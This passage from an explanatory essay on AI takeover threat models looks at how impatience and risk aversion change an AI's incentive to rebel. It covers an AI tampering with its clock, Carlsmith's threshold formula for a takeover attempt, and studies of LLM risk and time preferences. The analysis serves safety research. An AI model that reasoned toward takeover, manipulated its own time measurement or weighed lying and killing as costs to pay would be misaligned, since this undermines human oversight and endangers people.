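An impatient AI would also be expensive to pay. If an AI with α = 0.01 gave each day half the weight of the day before, it would need about $197 a day, instead of 10 cents, for its wages to be worth $393 to it. A promise of $633 in five years would be worth almost nothing to it. Training an AI to be risk-averse may nevertheless make it more impatient. Dhoot and colleagues trained four models to be risk-averse and found that all four became more inclined to prefer immediate rewards.

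#### Tampering with the clock

Salamon worries that an impatient AI would interfere with whatever it uses to measure time. Suppose it earns a reward of 1 every second and halves a reward's weight for each second its clock advances. Its whole future is then worth 2. If it can stop the clock, every later reward keeps its full weight, and a thousand more seconds are worth 1,000. Even an extremely impatient AI would want to stop its clock if it could do so quickly, and afterwards it would care about the distant future, including the gains from a takeover.

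An AI that discounted by actual time would gain nothing by changing a clock. The practical difficulty is making sure that training gives the AI a preference about actual time instead of about a clock reading it can alter.

#### Whether impatience could cause an early attempt

Impatience can prevent a takeover or hasten it, depending on how soon the gains would start. If they start at once, an impatient AI may try immediately while a patient one waits for better odds, like the two agents who could bid now or in five periods.

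If the gains come later, the impatient AI may never attempt a takeover. Suppose an AI with δ = 0.8 earns 1 per step, and a takeover would bring it 10 per step after a delay of ten steps. If failure would leave it with nothing, it needs a 93 percent chance of success for the attempt to be worthwhile. Steep discounting would therefore discourage slow takeovers, but it could cause early, badly prepared attempts at fast ones. People would probably defeat most of those attempts, and they would at least have a warning.

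### Other reasons to rebel or cooperate

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a broader list of conditions that an AI must meet for a takeover attempt to be rational. It must be able to make plans, carry them out and recognise takeover as an option. It must also care about outcomes far enough in the future for a takeover to be useful. For example, an AI that has to fetch coffee within five minutes gains nothing from a takeover that takes longer.

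Finally, the AI's incentives must favour the attempt. They depend on its chance of success, on how much it values success and dislikes failure, on what it can get peacefully, and on how strongly it objects to the necessary steps, such as lying or killing. If we treat that objection as a cost paid whether or not the attempt succeeds, the threshold probability from the start of the engineer's story becomes

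[u(peaceful option) + cost of objectionable steps − u(failure)] / [u(success) − u(failure)].

Suppose success is worth 1, failure 0 and the best peaceful option 0.3. An AI without scruples attempts a takeover if its chance of success is above 0.3. If the AI has a moral objection that lowers the value of any attempt by 0.3, the threshold rises to 0.6. If failure is also worth −1 instead of 0, the threshold rises to 0.8.

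Carlsmith argues that the classic case for expecting a takeover relies heavily on AIs being able to succeed easily and by many different routes. An AI like that hardly needs to consider failure, and if it refuses to lie, it can look for a route that doesn't require lying. A weaker AI may have only one or two routes, so even an imperfectly trained objection to deception could be enough to stop it. Besides relying on risk aversion, developers can therefore offer the AI more for cooperating, make a takeover less likely to succeed, and train the AI to object to the methods a takeover would require.

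### What current language models choose

Risk preferences vary widely between existing models. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) compared people and models in a betting game with coloured boxes and estimated each one's risk aversion from its choices. Gemini and one GPT model were more risk-averse than people, while Claude, DeepSeek and a second GPT model were strongly risk-seeking. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking may no longer hold.

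Ordinary safety training may already make models more cautious. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, studied 50 models and found that training them to be harmless, helpful and honest increased their risk aversion. A 10 percent higher score on ethics was associated with a 2 to 8 percent lower appetite for risk, and the caution persisted when the researchers tried to change it with prompts. But the study tested ordinary economic decisions, and such caution may not extend to enormous prizes, since Zhang and colleagues got cautious answers from Qwen3-8B only 2 percent of the time before special training.

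Tests of time preference give less consistent results. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) used a standard questionnaire with 27 choices between a smaller sum now and a larger one later. The answers are used to estimate a discount rate k, where a payment D days away is worth 1/(1 + kD) of its face value. Claude, Gemini and Qwen3-8B all had a k of 0.0016, compared with 0.013 for a human control group. At these rates, $100 in a year is worth about $63 now to the models and $17 to the people. Two Qwen models discounted about 1.6 times as steeply when the researchers gave them the persona of a heroin user.

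*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) gave models choices between smaller sums and later payments of $25, $55 or $85, and found that most did not respond to amounts and delays as a consistent discounter would. A discount rate that describes a model's answers to one questionnaire may therefore not predict its choices elsewhere.

It is also unclear whose preferences such questions measure. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) includes a conversation in which a model chose between 20 cents in four weeks and various smaller or equal sums sooner. When asked how it had decided, the model replied that it had no use for money and had relied on "a model of common human decision-making." This explanation may be inaccurate. If it is accurate, its choices are evidence of how it thinks people discount, but very little evidence of how it would act if it had goals and resources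 of its own.

A more informative test would let models keep and spend what they win, as Thornley and MacAskill propose. Researchers could then see whether a model wants anything that money can buy, and whether it would accept less money for a higher chance of getting it. But the prizes would still be small and the odds known, while an AI considering a takeover would have to estimate its own chance of success.
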